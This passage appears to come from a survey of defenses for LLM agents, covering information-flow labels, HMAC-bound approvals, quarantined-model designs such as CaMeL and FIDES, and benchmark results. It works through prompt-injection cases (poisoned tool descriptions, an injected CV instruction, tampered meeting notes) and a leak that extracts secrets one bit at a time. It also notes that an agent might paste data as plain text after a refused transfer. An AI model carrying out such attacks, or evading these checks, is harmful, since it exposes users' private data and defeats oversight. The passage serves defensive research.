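In HCP, one operation both checks a transfer and performs it. In a larger system, one service may make the decision while another sends the data, and a person may take an hour to approve the transfer. If the recipient changes in the meantime, the system could send data to an address that nobody checked. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

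SecureClaw closes the gap by tying each approval to one exact request. In Ma and Schmid's example, an agent must send an invoice to an approver. The agent has only the handle `INV_42` and a short summary of the invoice. It proposes sending the handle to the approver's address, and a trusted gateway assembles the full request:

ρ = (intent, caller, session, inputs, context)

The intent is the type of action, the inputs include the handle, and the context includes the recipient and the invoice's version. The gateway writes all of this in a fixed format, Canon(ρ), and computes a code from it:

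h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ))

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a message and a secret key into a short code. Nobody without the key can compute the right code, and changing the message changes the code. A policy engine checks a request to send an invoice and attaches its approval to the code for that request. A separate component, the executor, then recomputes the code from the request it is about to carry out. If the codes match and nobody has used the approval before, the executor retrieves the invoice and sends it. Changing the recipient would change the code, so the approval would no longer match the request.

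Only the executor can reach the email service, so an agent can't avoid the check by calling the service directly. Ma and Schmid tested the executor with 29 scripted requests. It accepted the four legitimate ones and refused all 25 hostile ones, which included requests with altered recipients, reused approvals and requests from the wrong session. These tests assume that every external action goes through the executor. If developers overlooked another route to the email service, an agent could use it to send email without approval.

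### How the checks perform in scripted tests

Liu tested HCP with fixed scripts. The first version of the test, from June 2026, had ten attacks in five groups:

- hidden instructions in tool descriptions
- attempts to read another person's resources
- broad approvals used in place of grants
- misuse of data pipes
- calls that broke the protocol's rules about sessions

One of the two data-pipe attacks sent personal information to a target that does not accept it, and the other tried to move a handle belonging to another caller. The revised version, from November 2026, has 18 attacks and adds 25 legitimate workflows so that a defense can't score well by refusing everything.

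| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| HCP | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| An independent gateway | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Common safeguards with a blocking content filter | 9 of 18 | 22 of 25 |

The gateway scored the same as HCP, so the test gives no reason to prefer HCP to another system that enforces authorization carefully. The results do suggest that enforcing authorization works better than judging the text. The safeguards in the third row represent precautions that developers can add to MCP without building a new runtime, such as scanning tool descriptions, asking for approval before each call, and checking identities and sessions. In the June version, these safeguards only warned about suspicious content, and six of the ten attacks succeeded, including both that used data pipes. A filter set to block suspicious content still let through half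 of the attacks in the larger set, and it stopped three legitimate workflows.

A filter has trouble with such cases because the text usually doesn't show whether sending it is permitted. In the spreadsheet example, a filter for phone numbers would either block both transfers or allow both. The text also doesn't show whether the caller owns the handle or has a grant for the target.

Liu also removed HCP's checks one at a time. Without grant matching, six attacks succeeded, and without the data-class check, one did. In the ten-attack version, removing the approval check exposed two cases and removing the ownership check exposed one. Each check therefore stops something the others miss. But Liu wrote every attack to cross a particular boundary, so the counts largely reflect how many attacks of each type the test contains and are a poor guide to how much each check matters. An organization whose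 agents mostly handle customer records might depend far more on the data-class check than on any other.

The same person designed the protocol, the attacks and the criteria for success, and only ten of the 18 attacks concern execution or data. The test is good evidence that HCP enforces the rules it was built to enforce. It can't be used to estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because the attacks are fixed scripts that don't change after a refusal. The test also doesn't include real MCP servers.

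In a later experiment with live models, Liu gave 24 tasks to three models, including a version of Gemini 3.6 Flash, and ran each with HCP, with an access-control list and with no check. An automated attacker knew its goal and the correct solution to the task, and had two rounds to adapt. Of the 216 combinations, 209 gave a clear result, and the attacker never reached its goal, even with no check. The experiment therefore could not measure how many successful attacks HCP would prevent.

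HCP enforced its grants when real models made the requests. Each grant covered only the writes in a reference solution to the task. In sessions with attacks but no check, the models attempted 44 writes outside those limits, and all 44 went through. Under HCP they attempted 75, and HCP refused all of them. Some of those refusals may have blocked an acceptable way of doing the task that differed from the reference solution.

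### The same data as an ordinary argument

All the checks on a data pipe start from a handle, but an agent can send data without one. Suppose the agent from the earlier example reads the full customer spreadsheet, as its grant allows, which puts the names and phone numbers in the model's context. The agent then makes an ordinary call to the chat tool and types three of the phone numbers into the message.

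HCP blocked this information from being sent to the same channel through a pipe, but it permits the call because the agent has a grant for the channel and the message is a string with no data class for the runtime to compare. Liu tested this route and found that, after an authorized full read, the agent could pass content as an ordinary argument even though the pipe would have blocked it.

This limitation is serious because it makes the data pipe optional. An attacker who controls the model's choices can make it read the file and paste the contents. An agent that isn't under attack might do the same to finish its task after the runtime refuses a transfer. The runtime could add another content filter that searches each message for exact copies of restricted data, but a paraphrase or a translation would get through.

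### Sealed reads

A sealed read blocks the route by giving the agent a handle instead of the text. The agent can use the handle in data pipes but cannot open it. It can still import the spreadsheet into Salesforce, which requires only the handle, but it can't paste a phone number from the spreadsheet into a chat message, because the text never reaches the model.

As a result, HCP also refuses legitimate requests to display the data. A user who owns the spreadsheet and asks the agent for a customer's phone number gets a refusal, just as an attacker would. HCP could allow some of these requests by treating the user's own screen as a target, since a transfer to a screen would not have to pass through the model. FlowFence does this for camera images, which the camera app allows other apps to send to the home's display. This would let the user see stored data as it is, but it would not let the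 agent answer questions about the data.

Sealing also has no effect on text the agent has already read. If the agent read the spreadsheet before someone sealed it, or the user typed a phone number into the conversation, the agent can still send that text as an ordinary argument. It can do the same with an unsealed copy it finds in an old email. An administrator therefore has to seal every source of the data before the agent first reads it.

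SecureClaw's gateway replaces protected content with a handle but adds a short summary to help the agent plan. For the invoice, the summary might be "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". Fixed rules, not a language model, produce these summaries. The rules keep at most eight fields or items from each group, cut long text after 512 characters, and replace identifiers such as email addresses and account numbers with tokens. Ma and Schmid treat the summary as declassification, so the agent can tell the user, or anyone else it has permission to write to, when the invoice is due.

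Their experiments show that withholding the text prevents leaks that a check on outgoing actions would miss. They used AgentLeak, a benchmark for systems in which several agents work together and may pass private data to one another in messages or through shared memory. On a sample of 24 attacked tasks, they switched off SecureClaw's two protections separately and together:

| Configuration | Tasks with leaks between agents | Tasks with leaks into shared memory |
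|---|---|---|
| Handles and executor's checks | 0 | 0 |
| Handles only | 0 | 0 |
| Executor's checks only | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 6 | 1 |

The sample is small, so the differences between the last two rows mean little. The difference between the rows with and without handles is easier to explain, because an agent that lacks the text can't pass it on. The executor can refuse to send an email, but by then one agent may already have given the private data to another.

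The full test of 496 attacked tasks shows the same contrast. Without any defense, private data leaked in 94% of them. The rate was the same with Faramesh, a system that authorizes actions but leaves the text with the agent. SecureClaw reduced it to 3.2%, or 16 tasks, and in 15 of those the leak was in the agent's final answer. All these runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the rates for current agents may be quite different.

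The protection depends on correctly identifying which fields to hide. Leaks increased when Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss some protected fields, but marking too many fields did little harm within the range they tested. A cautious administrator would therefore mark a field when in doubt, at least for tasks that mostly move data around.

Some tasks require the agent to read the data itself. The agent that prepares an executive summary has to compare the salary figures with industry benchmarks, which it can't do from a handle or an eight-field extract. A data pipe can't check the summary it then writes, because that text has no handle.

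## How do labels follow data through a language model?

To check text that the model writes itself, such as the executive summary, the runtime must first label it. Anything in the model's context may have influenced the text, so the safe default is to give each output the join of all the labels in that context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this a conservative over-approximation. The label may be stricter than necessary, but it never omits a restriction that should apply.

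This combined label is the context label. It becomes stricter as the agent reads more, and it never loosens during a session unless someone authorizes an exception.

### Labels that list readers

Costa and colleagues label confidential data with the set of people who may read it. If one document has the readers {A, B, C} and another has {B, C, D}, only B and C may read text that draws on both. The join is an intersection because each name in a label is a permission, whereas in Denning's records system it was a union because each category added a restriction. Integrity labels usually have only two values, trusted and untrusted, and anything that mixes the two kinds of data is untrusted.

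The rule settles the case of Alex's unanswered mail. Priya's preview of the sales figures has the label {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's question about them has the label {Alex, Marco}. Once the model has read both messages, the context label is

{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Here ⊔ is the join, which Denning wrote as ⊕. Anything the model writes from now on carries the label {Alex}, so the runtime will not send it to Marco. This block doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the sales figures in the reply, so it still applies if the model paraphrases them.

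The same rule blocks a reply that only promises Marco an answer tomorrow, and even a thank-you note to Priya. Order also matters. If the agent answers Marco before it opens Priya's message, the context label is still {Alex, Marco}, so the rule allows the reply.

### The tracking loop

Costa and colleagues built this kind of tracking into FIDES, a planner from Microsoft, where a planner is the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next. FIDES can also hide data from the model in variables, but the basic tracking loop works without that. In simplified form:

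```
context = [system message, user's request]
context_label = (trusted, everyone may read)

repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    reply_label = context_label
    if reply is a final answer:
        return reply, labeled reply_label

    call = the tool and arguments in reply, all labeled reply_label
    if call violates the policy:
        stop

    result = run(call)
    result_label = join(reply_label, labels of all data the tool read)
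    give everything the tool wrote the label result_label

    add reply and result to context
    context_label = join(context_label, result_label)
```

The model can propose any tool call, but the loop checks the call's labels before running it. In this version a violation ends the run, though Kolluri and colleagues note that a system can ask a person for approval instead. A tool can put one label on its whole result or a different label on each field, so an email's subject and body can have a different label from its sender's address.

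Labeling what a tool writes prevents an agent from removing a label by storing data and reading it back. If the agent saves a confidential summary as a note and opens the note later, the summary still has its old label. In an example from *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one tool may send private messages and another returns sent messages as public data. Without such labels, an agent could make private data public by sending it to the user in a message and reading the message back. To prevent this, the runtime must know which stored data each tool reads and writes.

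### Two basic policies

Labels don't restrict anything until a policy refers to them. Costa and colleagues define two basic policies, which Kolluri and colleagues later named trusted action and permitted flow. Suppose the agent proposes to call a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ. Let ℓ be the label on the decision to call f, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels on the arguments.

- **Trusted action:** integrity(ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = trusted
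- **Permitted flow:** if the call sends data d to recipients R, then R ⊆ readers(d)

The trusted action policy requires that no untrusted data influenced the call, and the permitted flow policy requires that every recipient is allowed to read the data. A runtime can apply either policy alone, require both, or accept a call that satisfies at least one.

| Proposed call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Both | Either |
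|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reading only trusted mail, send Priya her own figures | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| After reading only trusted mail, send Priya's figures to Marco | Run | Refuse | Refuse | Run |
| After reading only a stranger's email, reply to the stranger | Refuse | Run | Refuse | Run |
| After reading a stranger's issue, publish private files | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Trusted action by itself stops an injected instruction from causing any call the policy covers, because the context becomes untrusted once the model reads the instruction. It does not stop a model from leaking data by mistake while working from trusted sources.

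The permitted-flow policy alone does not prevent prompt injection. An attacker's text could still make the agent delete files or send an unwanted message to someone allowed to read its contents. But the policy limits the damage, because private data can reach only people already allowed to read it.

When a runtime enforces both policies, data goes only to permitted readers, and no attacker has a part in the decision to send it. Kolluri and colleagues are less strict: they require trusted action for consequential tools in general, but let a tool that sends data satisfy either policy. The agent may therefore send data anywhere if its context is trusted, but only to permitted readers if its context is untrusted, so that an injection can't make it send the data to anyone else.

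Costa and colleagues compare such releases from a trusted context to robust declassification, and argue that we can assume they are intentional. The second row of the table is a counterexample, because neither Alex nor Priya meant Marco to have the figures. No attacker influenced the release, but the model made a bad decision. The office agents in AgentCIScope also leaked protected facts without any attacker, so an organization that worries about careless disclosure should require permitted flow in every case.

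Neither policy covers the agent's final answer by default. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, though they note that a runtime can also check replies. Checking replies would matter if several people could see the conversation.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that the tracking loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the data that the tools can reach. As before, d₁ =Low d₂ means that their public parts are the same. Take any run, or the beginning of any run, that starts from d₁, and let g be the combined effect of its steps on the stored data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run and every d₂,

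d₁ =Low d₂ implies g(d₁) =Low g(d₂)

Under explicit secrecy, repeating the same steps with different secrets would produce the same public data. Noninterference would require running the agent again from d₂, where the different secrets might lead it to take different steps. Because explicit secrecy keeps the steps fixed, it does not cover anything an observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps.

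Suppose an agent reads Alex's private calendar and turns on the porch light only if Alex is away. The call to the light has no arguments, so no calendar data goes into it. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy, because repeating the call with a different calendar would turn on the same light. But it violates noninterference, because anyone who sees the light and knows this rule can tell that Alex is out.

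Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would effectively forbid any call with public effects once the agent had read something secret. TaintDroid and some web browsers make the same compromise. The weaker property does not limit what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The formal model also excludes the timing of calls and the size of network packets. The proof assumes that the language model always gives the same reply to the same context, but deployed models normally choose their words partly at random.

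### Noninterference in the LLMbda calculus

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a stronger guarantee that also covers control flow. LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents. Its programs can send prompts to a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and a conversation's label is the join of the labels on everything sent to it. Like Fenton's machine, the language also keeps a label for the program's current position. Code written by a model runs at the label of the conversation that produced it, so its results can't have a looser label.

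Control flow matters more for agents that write code, because the code can turn a secret into a long series of branches. Garby and colleagues found Fenton's leak in CaMeL, an agent whose model plans a task by writing restricted Python. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. Generated code could therefore use a variable that keeps its public label to record whether an account balance exceeds a threshold, and then send an email only if that variable is true. LLMbda halts a program that tries to add to a public conversation in code whose execution depends on a secret.

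Myers and Liskov pointed out that halting can reveal one bit. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL made this leak worse because its retry loop ran outside the part of the program that tracks labels. By triggering the halt repeatedly, an attacker could extract an entire secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the tracked program, so each attempt inherits the labels of the failed one before it.

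Because a model's replies are partly random, the guarantee compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of everything an observer might see under two different secrets. Each may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. Strict noninterference would require μ = ν. Garby and colleagues require only that some ω exists, with a total of at most 1, such that

μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every outcome x

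If every run finishes, this forces μ and ν to be equal. If not, the difference between them is limited:

½ Σ |μ(x) − ν(x)| ≤ (s(μ) + s(ν)) / 2

Here s is the probability that a run doesn't finish. For example, if runs fail to finish 10% of the time under one secret and 20% under the other, the left side is at most 0.15. So a program can leak a secret only through unfinished runs, but a program that often fails to finish could still leak a lot.

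The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that generate code. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They also proved that their interpreter, which calls the model, matches the theory, and that endorsing untrusted data can't cause a secret to leak.

An agent written in LLMbda ran the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in data agents read. Across three models and three repetitions of each case, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, an attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan had endorsed those contents. Two thirds of the attacks needed actions that the agent's plan would never have included, so they would have failed even without labels. The remaining third,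 which included both successful attacks, is the better test of label tracking.

The attacks were mainly meant to cause harmful actions, so the support for LLMbda's confidentiality guarantee comes more from the proof than from this test. The proof treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A real mail server or database is outside the program, and developers must label its data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

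### Rewriting the output from fewer inputs

LLMbda's guarantee doesn't make the context label finer. After reading Priya's and Marco's messages in the same conversation, an LLMbda agent would be as restricted as one running the FIDES loop. Several research groups have tried to find the inputs a model actually used, so that the output doesn't have to carry the labels of the unused ones.

The possible gain depends on the task. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. A long agent session may well contain more irrelevant material than a single prompt. But dropping a label is dangerous if the estimate of influence is wrong. If the software wrongly classifies Priya's message as having no influence on a reply that quotes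 it, the sales figures can go to Marco.

One way to avoid this is to have the model regenerate its output without the inputs that seem irrelevant. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced a response and generates a new response from those alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels and is about as useful as the original. According to Zhong and colleagues, the search compares outputs from different subsets of the inputs and keeps the smallest subset that gives a similar result. The number of subsets grows exponentially, and even an optimized search takes 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical lattice of four to six levels. The method also labels only responses and does not check tool calls.

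Zhong and colleagues designed RTBAS to do something similar for tool calls, but more efficiently. Before each step, a screener estimates which regions of the conversation are relevant. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions and blanks out every region whose label is stricter than the joined label. The model then chooses its next action based on what remains. If the joined label violates the policy for that action, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the action.

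One version of the screener asks a second language model to list the relevant regions by number. The other uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each output token depends on each input token. A small open model computes the scores for a draft of the next message, and a small neural network uses them to classify each region as relevant or not. Zhong and colleagues trained this network on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

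On AgentDojo, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy. Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 privacy test cases about payments, flights and shopping. The ideal system would ask for confirmation exactly when a call needed private data.

| Method | Cases with an unnecessary confirmation | Cases with a missed confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| Confirm every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
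| RTBAS with a second model | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

Both screeners struck a better balance than either extreme, though they were tested on a small set of cases. They were less reliable at identifying which kinds of private data were involved. The second model gave exactly the right set of labels for 70% of tool calls. The attention screener did so for 57%, no better than assuming that every call uses all the private data in the context.

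Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the model never sees the blanked regions. A missed confirmation therefore tends to cause a failed task rather than a leak. This argument works for explicit flows and applies to Siddiqui's method too, but it does not fully cover implicit flows. The screener reads the private data before deciding what to blank out, so its decision can depend on a secret, and an observer may be able to infer something about that secret from what the agent does next.

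### Measuring influence directly

It takes less computation to keep the original output and measure how much each input affected it. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), a project at Columbia University, does this with a method called geometric information flow. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. GIF estimates how much the probabilities of the next token would shift if the embeddings in one part of the input changed slightly.

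In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF assigns the injected text 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria and 16 for neutral context. These figures suggest that the injected text controlled the decision.

To define the measure, let U be a small random change to the embeddings, with variance τ, and let Y be the next token. The true flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much Y reveals about U. Computing it exactly would take too long, so Štorek and colleagues use an approximation:

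M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

The matrix J describes how the model's internal state responds to a change in the embeddings. W converts that state into a score for each possible next token, and F describes how the token probabilities respond to a change in the scores. The I in the second formula is the identity matrix. Štorek and colleagues prove that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ)

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. They call this local soundness, since it holds only for small changes around one prompt, and only if the model responds smoothly to them.

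Even GIF is expensive to compute for a large model, so the software estimates the sum of M's diagonal entries from random samples. If the estimate T is within a fraction ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, then with the same probability

I(U; Y) ≤ (τ/2) · T/(1 − ε) + o(τ)

The guarantee therefore still holds with this kind of estimation error, but with a somewhat higher bound and a small chance of failure. By the paper's formula, keeping the error to at most 10% with 99% confidence takes 402 samples. Ranking the inputs by influence takes far less computation, and the experiments use only the ranking. A language model then sees the highest-ranked passages and decides whether to allow the call, so the proof doesn't cover the final decision.

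Štorek and colleagues tested how well the rankings separate runs with a violation from runs without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they counted the 50 highest-ranked tokens and averaged over six models, GIF scored 0.91 on AgentDojo, 0.92 on another prompt-injection benchmark, and 0.75 on AgentDAM, which tests for privacy leaks. Their version of RTBAS's attention method scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57 on the same benchmarks. GIF is therefore better at finding the instruction that hijacked an agent than at finding the private data that leaked.

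Xu and colleagues point out that influence measured this way can be close to zero even for the input that determined the answer. This happens when a model is almost certain of its next token, because a small change to the input then barely affects the probabilities. In GIF, every entry of F approaches zero. One in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens, and a model that copies a phone number from its context may be just as certain of each digit. Local soundness still holds, but a low score doesn't show that the output is independent of the input.

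Xu and colleagues built Sightline, which uses attention scores instead. They prove that in transformers, the standard design for language models, an input can, to a first approximation, affect the output only if later positions attend to it. But a model may attend to an input without using it, and even very weak attention can carry decisive information. Sightline therefore learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, and sets its threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of true flows.

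With that share set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows in tests on four models and removed 44–66% of unnecessary labels. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past a policy against untrusted data. But the 1% limit assumes that new calls resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker can write text that resembles none of them. Because the runtime doesn't regenerate the output, restricted data leaves with too loose a label when Sightline misses a flow.

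Designers who want certainty still use the full join. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that receives the agent's context label with every command. The shell labels the command's output with the join of that label and the labels of the files and network sources the command uses.

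## How can an agent use data that its planner never reads?

The full join restricts an agent only after restricted data enters its planner's context. If the data stays outside, the context label doesn't change, and the agent can keep sending other messages. Handles keep data outside the context when the agent only has to move it from one tool to another. But a model has to read the text to summarize a spreadsheet or find a date in an email. Several agent designs give this job to a quarantined model, which can process untrusted or private data but cannot call tools.

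### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and calls tools, but never sees content that an attacker might have written. A quarantined model reads that content. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, stores the content in variables and runs the tools.

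If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work proceeds as follows:

1. The planner requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner requests that the user see `$VAR2`, and the controller displays the summary.

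The planner receives only the variables' names. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting mail. Its summary might repeat the instruction, so the controller must also keep the summary from the planner. Willison allows one exception, for answers that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

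Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake that passed untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection. The displayed text might also defeat it by persuading a user to copy an encoded block of private data into a form on the attacker's website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in the pattern. Willison (2025) gives an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, in which a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner can write a correct plan without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. An attacker who can add text to the notes can make that model return a different address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends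 the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL's program and interpreter

The DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), addresses this flaw with CaMeL, the agent in which Garby and colleagues found a version of Fenton's leak. Its planner turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python before any tool runs. If the user wants to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting, the program looks roughly like this:

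```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. It also attaches tags, called capabilities, that work as labels. Here `address` comes from `email`, so it is as untrusted as the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against these tags. The policy might let `send_email` run if the recipient is a known address, and otherwise ask the user. The policy can also require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. That rule would stop Bob's document from going to the attacker, even though the plan is what the user asked for.

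CaMeL therefore has two separate protections. The first, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, limits the agent to the paths in a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one. The second protection comes from the policies, which guard against manipulated arguments. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a fixed plan doesn't provide this second protection by itself.

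The tags must also account for branches in the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agents with two models, describes a plan that sends the number 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and 0 if it gives another. Neither number comes from private data, but the recipient learns the answer. CaMeL has a strict mode that tags such dependencies, but the leak that Garby and colleagues found shows that tracking them completely is hard. The formal analysis also finds that an attacker who can see refused calls with their arguments may learn private data from them, but that showing only the refused tool's name is harmless.

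The planner never receives a tool's output, so the planner's provider doesn't see it either. Willison points out that a planner in the cloud could work with a smaller quarantined model on the user's own computer. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system with a similar division, in which the cloud model receives a row of asterisks in place of any classified file, while a separate trusted model can read the file and produce a classified answer. The system has a second output channel that only the user can see, so an agent can show its user a classified phone number without reading it. HCP's sealed reads do not allow this.

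### How well CaMeL works

Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in the CaMeL paper's evaluation on AgentDojo. In one, the attacker had changed a document describing a payment, as in the two attacks that defeated the LLMbda agent. The paper places this case outside its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews verbatim, including the attacker's sentence, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

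Other researchers have since run CaMeL themselves. Ma and Schmid adapted it to the full AgentDojo benchmark, where none of 629 attacks succeeded. But it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for their own system, SecureClaw. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies switched off and on, repeating each of the 16 tasks three times:

| Model | Policies | Attacks that succeeded, in completed runs | Tasks completed without an attack |
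|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all of the attacks before any policy applied. The policies stopped the remaining few but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can cause new actions, so these results don't show the policies' full value. Only a policy can stop an attack that needs no new action, like the one on Bob's document.

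In two of the five successes, the fixed plan gave almost no protection. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't read the file, so it wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Such a program satisfies the definition of control-flow integrity, but an attacker who controls the file can still call any tool.

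Writing the whole plan in advance makes tasks harder to complete, even without policies. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to each tool. With policies off, CaMeL still lowered the completion rate on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

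The difficulty grows when the planner must prepare for many possible situations. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. This approach retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models that could look at the screen before each step.

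### Hiding only what would restrict the planner

FIDES, whose tracking loop appears in the previous section, chooses one action at a time, so it can react to what it finds. It also hides less. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label ℓ of each field with the context label ℓ_c. It hides the field in a variable only if

ℓ ⋢ ℓ_c

which means that data labeled ℓ may not flow into a context labeled ℓ_c without making the context label stricter. The planner can read everything else directly. In an email, for example, it might see a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated, but get only a variable for the body.

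Each variable keeps its own label. When the planner passes a variable to a tool, FIDES can check that label separately from the label on the decision to call the tool. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted message body but require that the planner choose the action and recipient in a trusted context.

Variables would also make the confidentiality rule less restrictive for Alex's mail. Suppose Alex asks the agent to tell Marco that an answer will come tomorrow. If Priya's sales figures are in a variable, they don't affect the context label, so the agent can write to Marco. If it tries to put the variable in the message, the label {Alex, Priya} blocks the call.

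When the planner can't continue without information about a variable's contents, FIDES gives it two options. It can inspect the variable, which copies the content into its context and joins the content's label to the context label. Or it can query a quarantined model about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables in the query.

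Costa and colleagues add a way to make inspection safer. The planner specifies the type of answer it wants, and constrained decoding, which stops a model from writing anything outside a given format, enforces it. FIDES records the type in the label and orders types by how much information they can carry:

Boolean ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ string

A Boolean (true or false) carries at most 1 bit, and a choice from k options carries at most log₂ k bits. A string can carry any amount, including a complete set of malicious instructions. A policy can therefore let the planner act on an untrusted Boolean but not on an untrusted string. This exception is a limited form of endorsement, or of declassification when the data is private.

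This limit applies to a single answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so a runtime that exempts Booleans also has to limit how many the planner may read. Even one bit can be sensitive, for example if it reveals whether a patient has a disease. Garby and colleagues add that someone reviewing a run can't tell whether a value that passed under such an exception was harmless or a leak.

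Other designs also use short answers. In an example that Willison summarizes, an agent must send this month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only a Boolean indicating whether the file is relevant. Text in a malicious file could get that file included, but it can't change the recipient. *SPA* (2026) has its quarantined model answer in a format that the planner specifies, without access to tools or to a memory of the plan. *APPA* (2026) has a parent agent choose the format before a child agent reads untrusted data. The answer remains untrusted unless the system's deployer has explicitly chosen to trust answers in that format. This seems safer than exempting every Boolean, because the deployer knows what the answer will be used for.

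### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues use three tasks to show what each part of FIDES adds. Each task involves the three latest emails in a mailbox, which may contain malicious instructions. The policy allows the planner to choose tool calls based only on trusted data.

| Task | Steps | What the planner learns from the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Forward them to a colleague | Read the emails into a variable; send the variable | Nothing |
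| Send the colleague a summary | Read the emails into a variable; have the quarantined model summarize it; send the summary's variable | Nothing |
| Create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting | Read the emails into a variable; ask the quarantined model whether there is a request; inspect the Boolean; if it is true, have the model extract the details into a variable; create the event from that variable | One bit |

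An ordinary planner can perform all three tasks, but it violates the policy each time because the emails are in its context when it chooses the second call. Forwarding needs only variables. Summarizing also needs the quarantined model, since otherwise the planner would have to inspect the emails. The meeting task needs a policy exception as well, because the planner bases its decision on an untrusted Boolean.

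The meeting task differs from the others because the right actions depend on what the emails say. Let A(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is d. A task is data-independent if some sequence works for every possible d:

⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅

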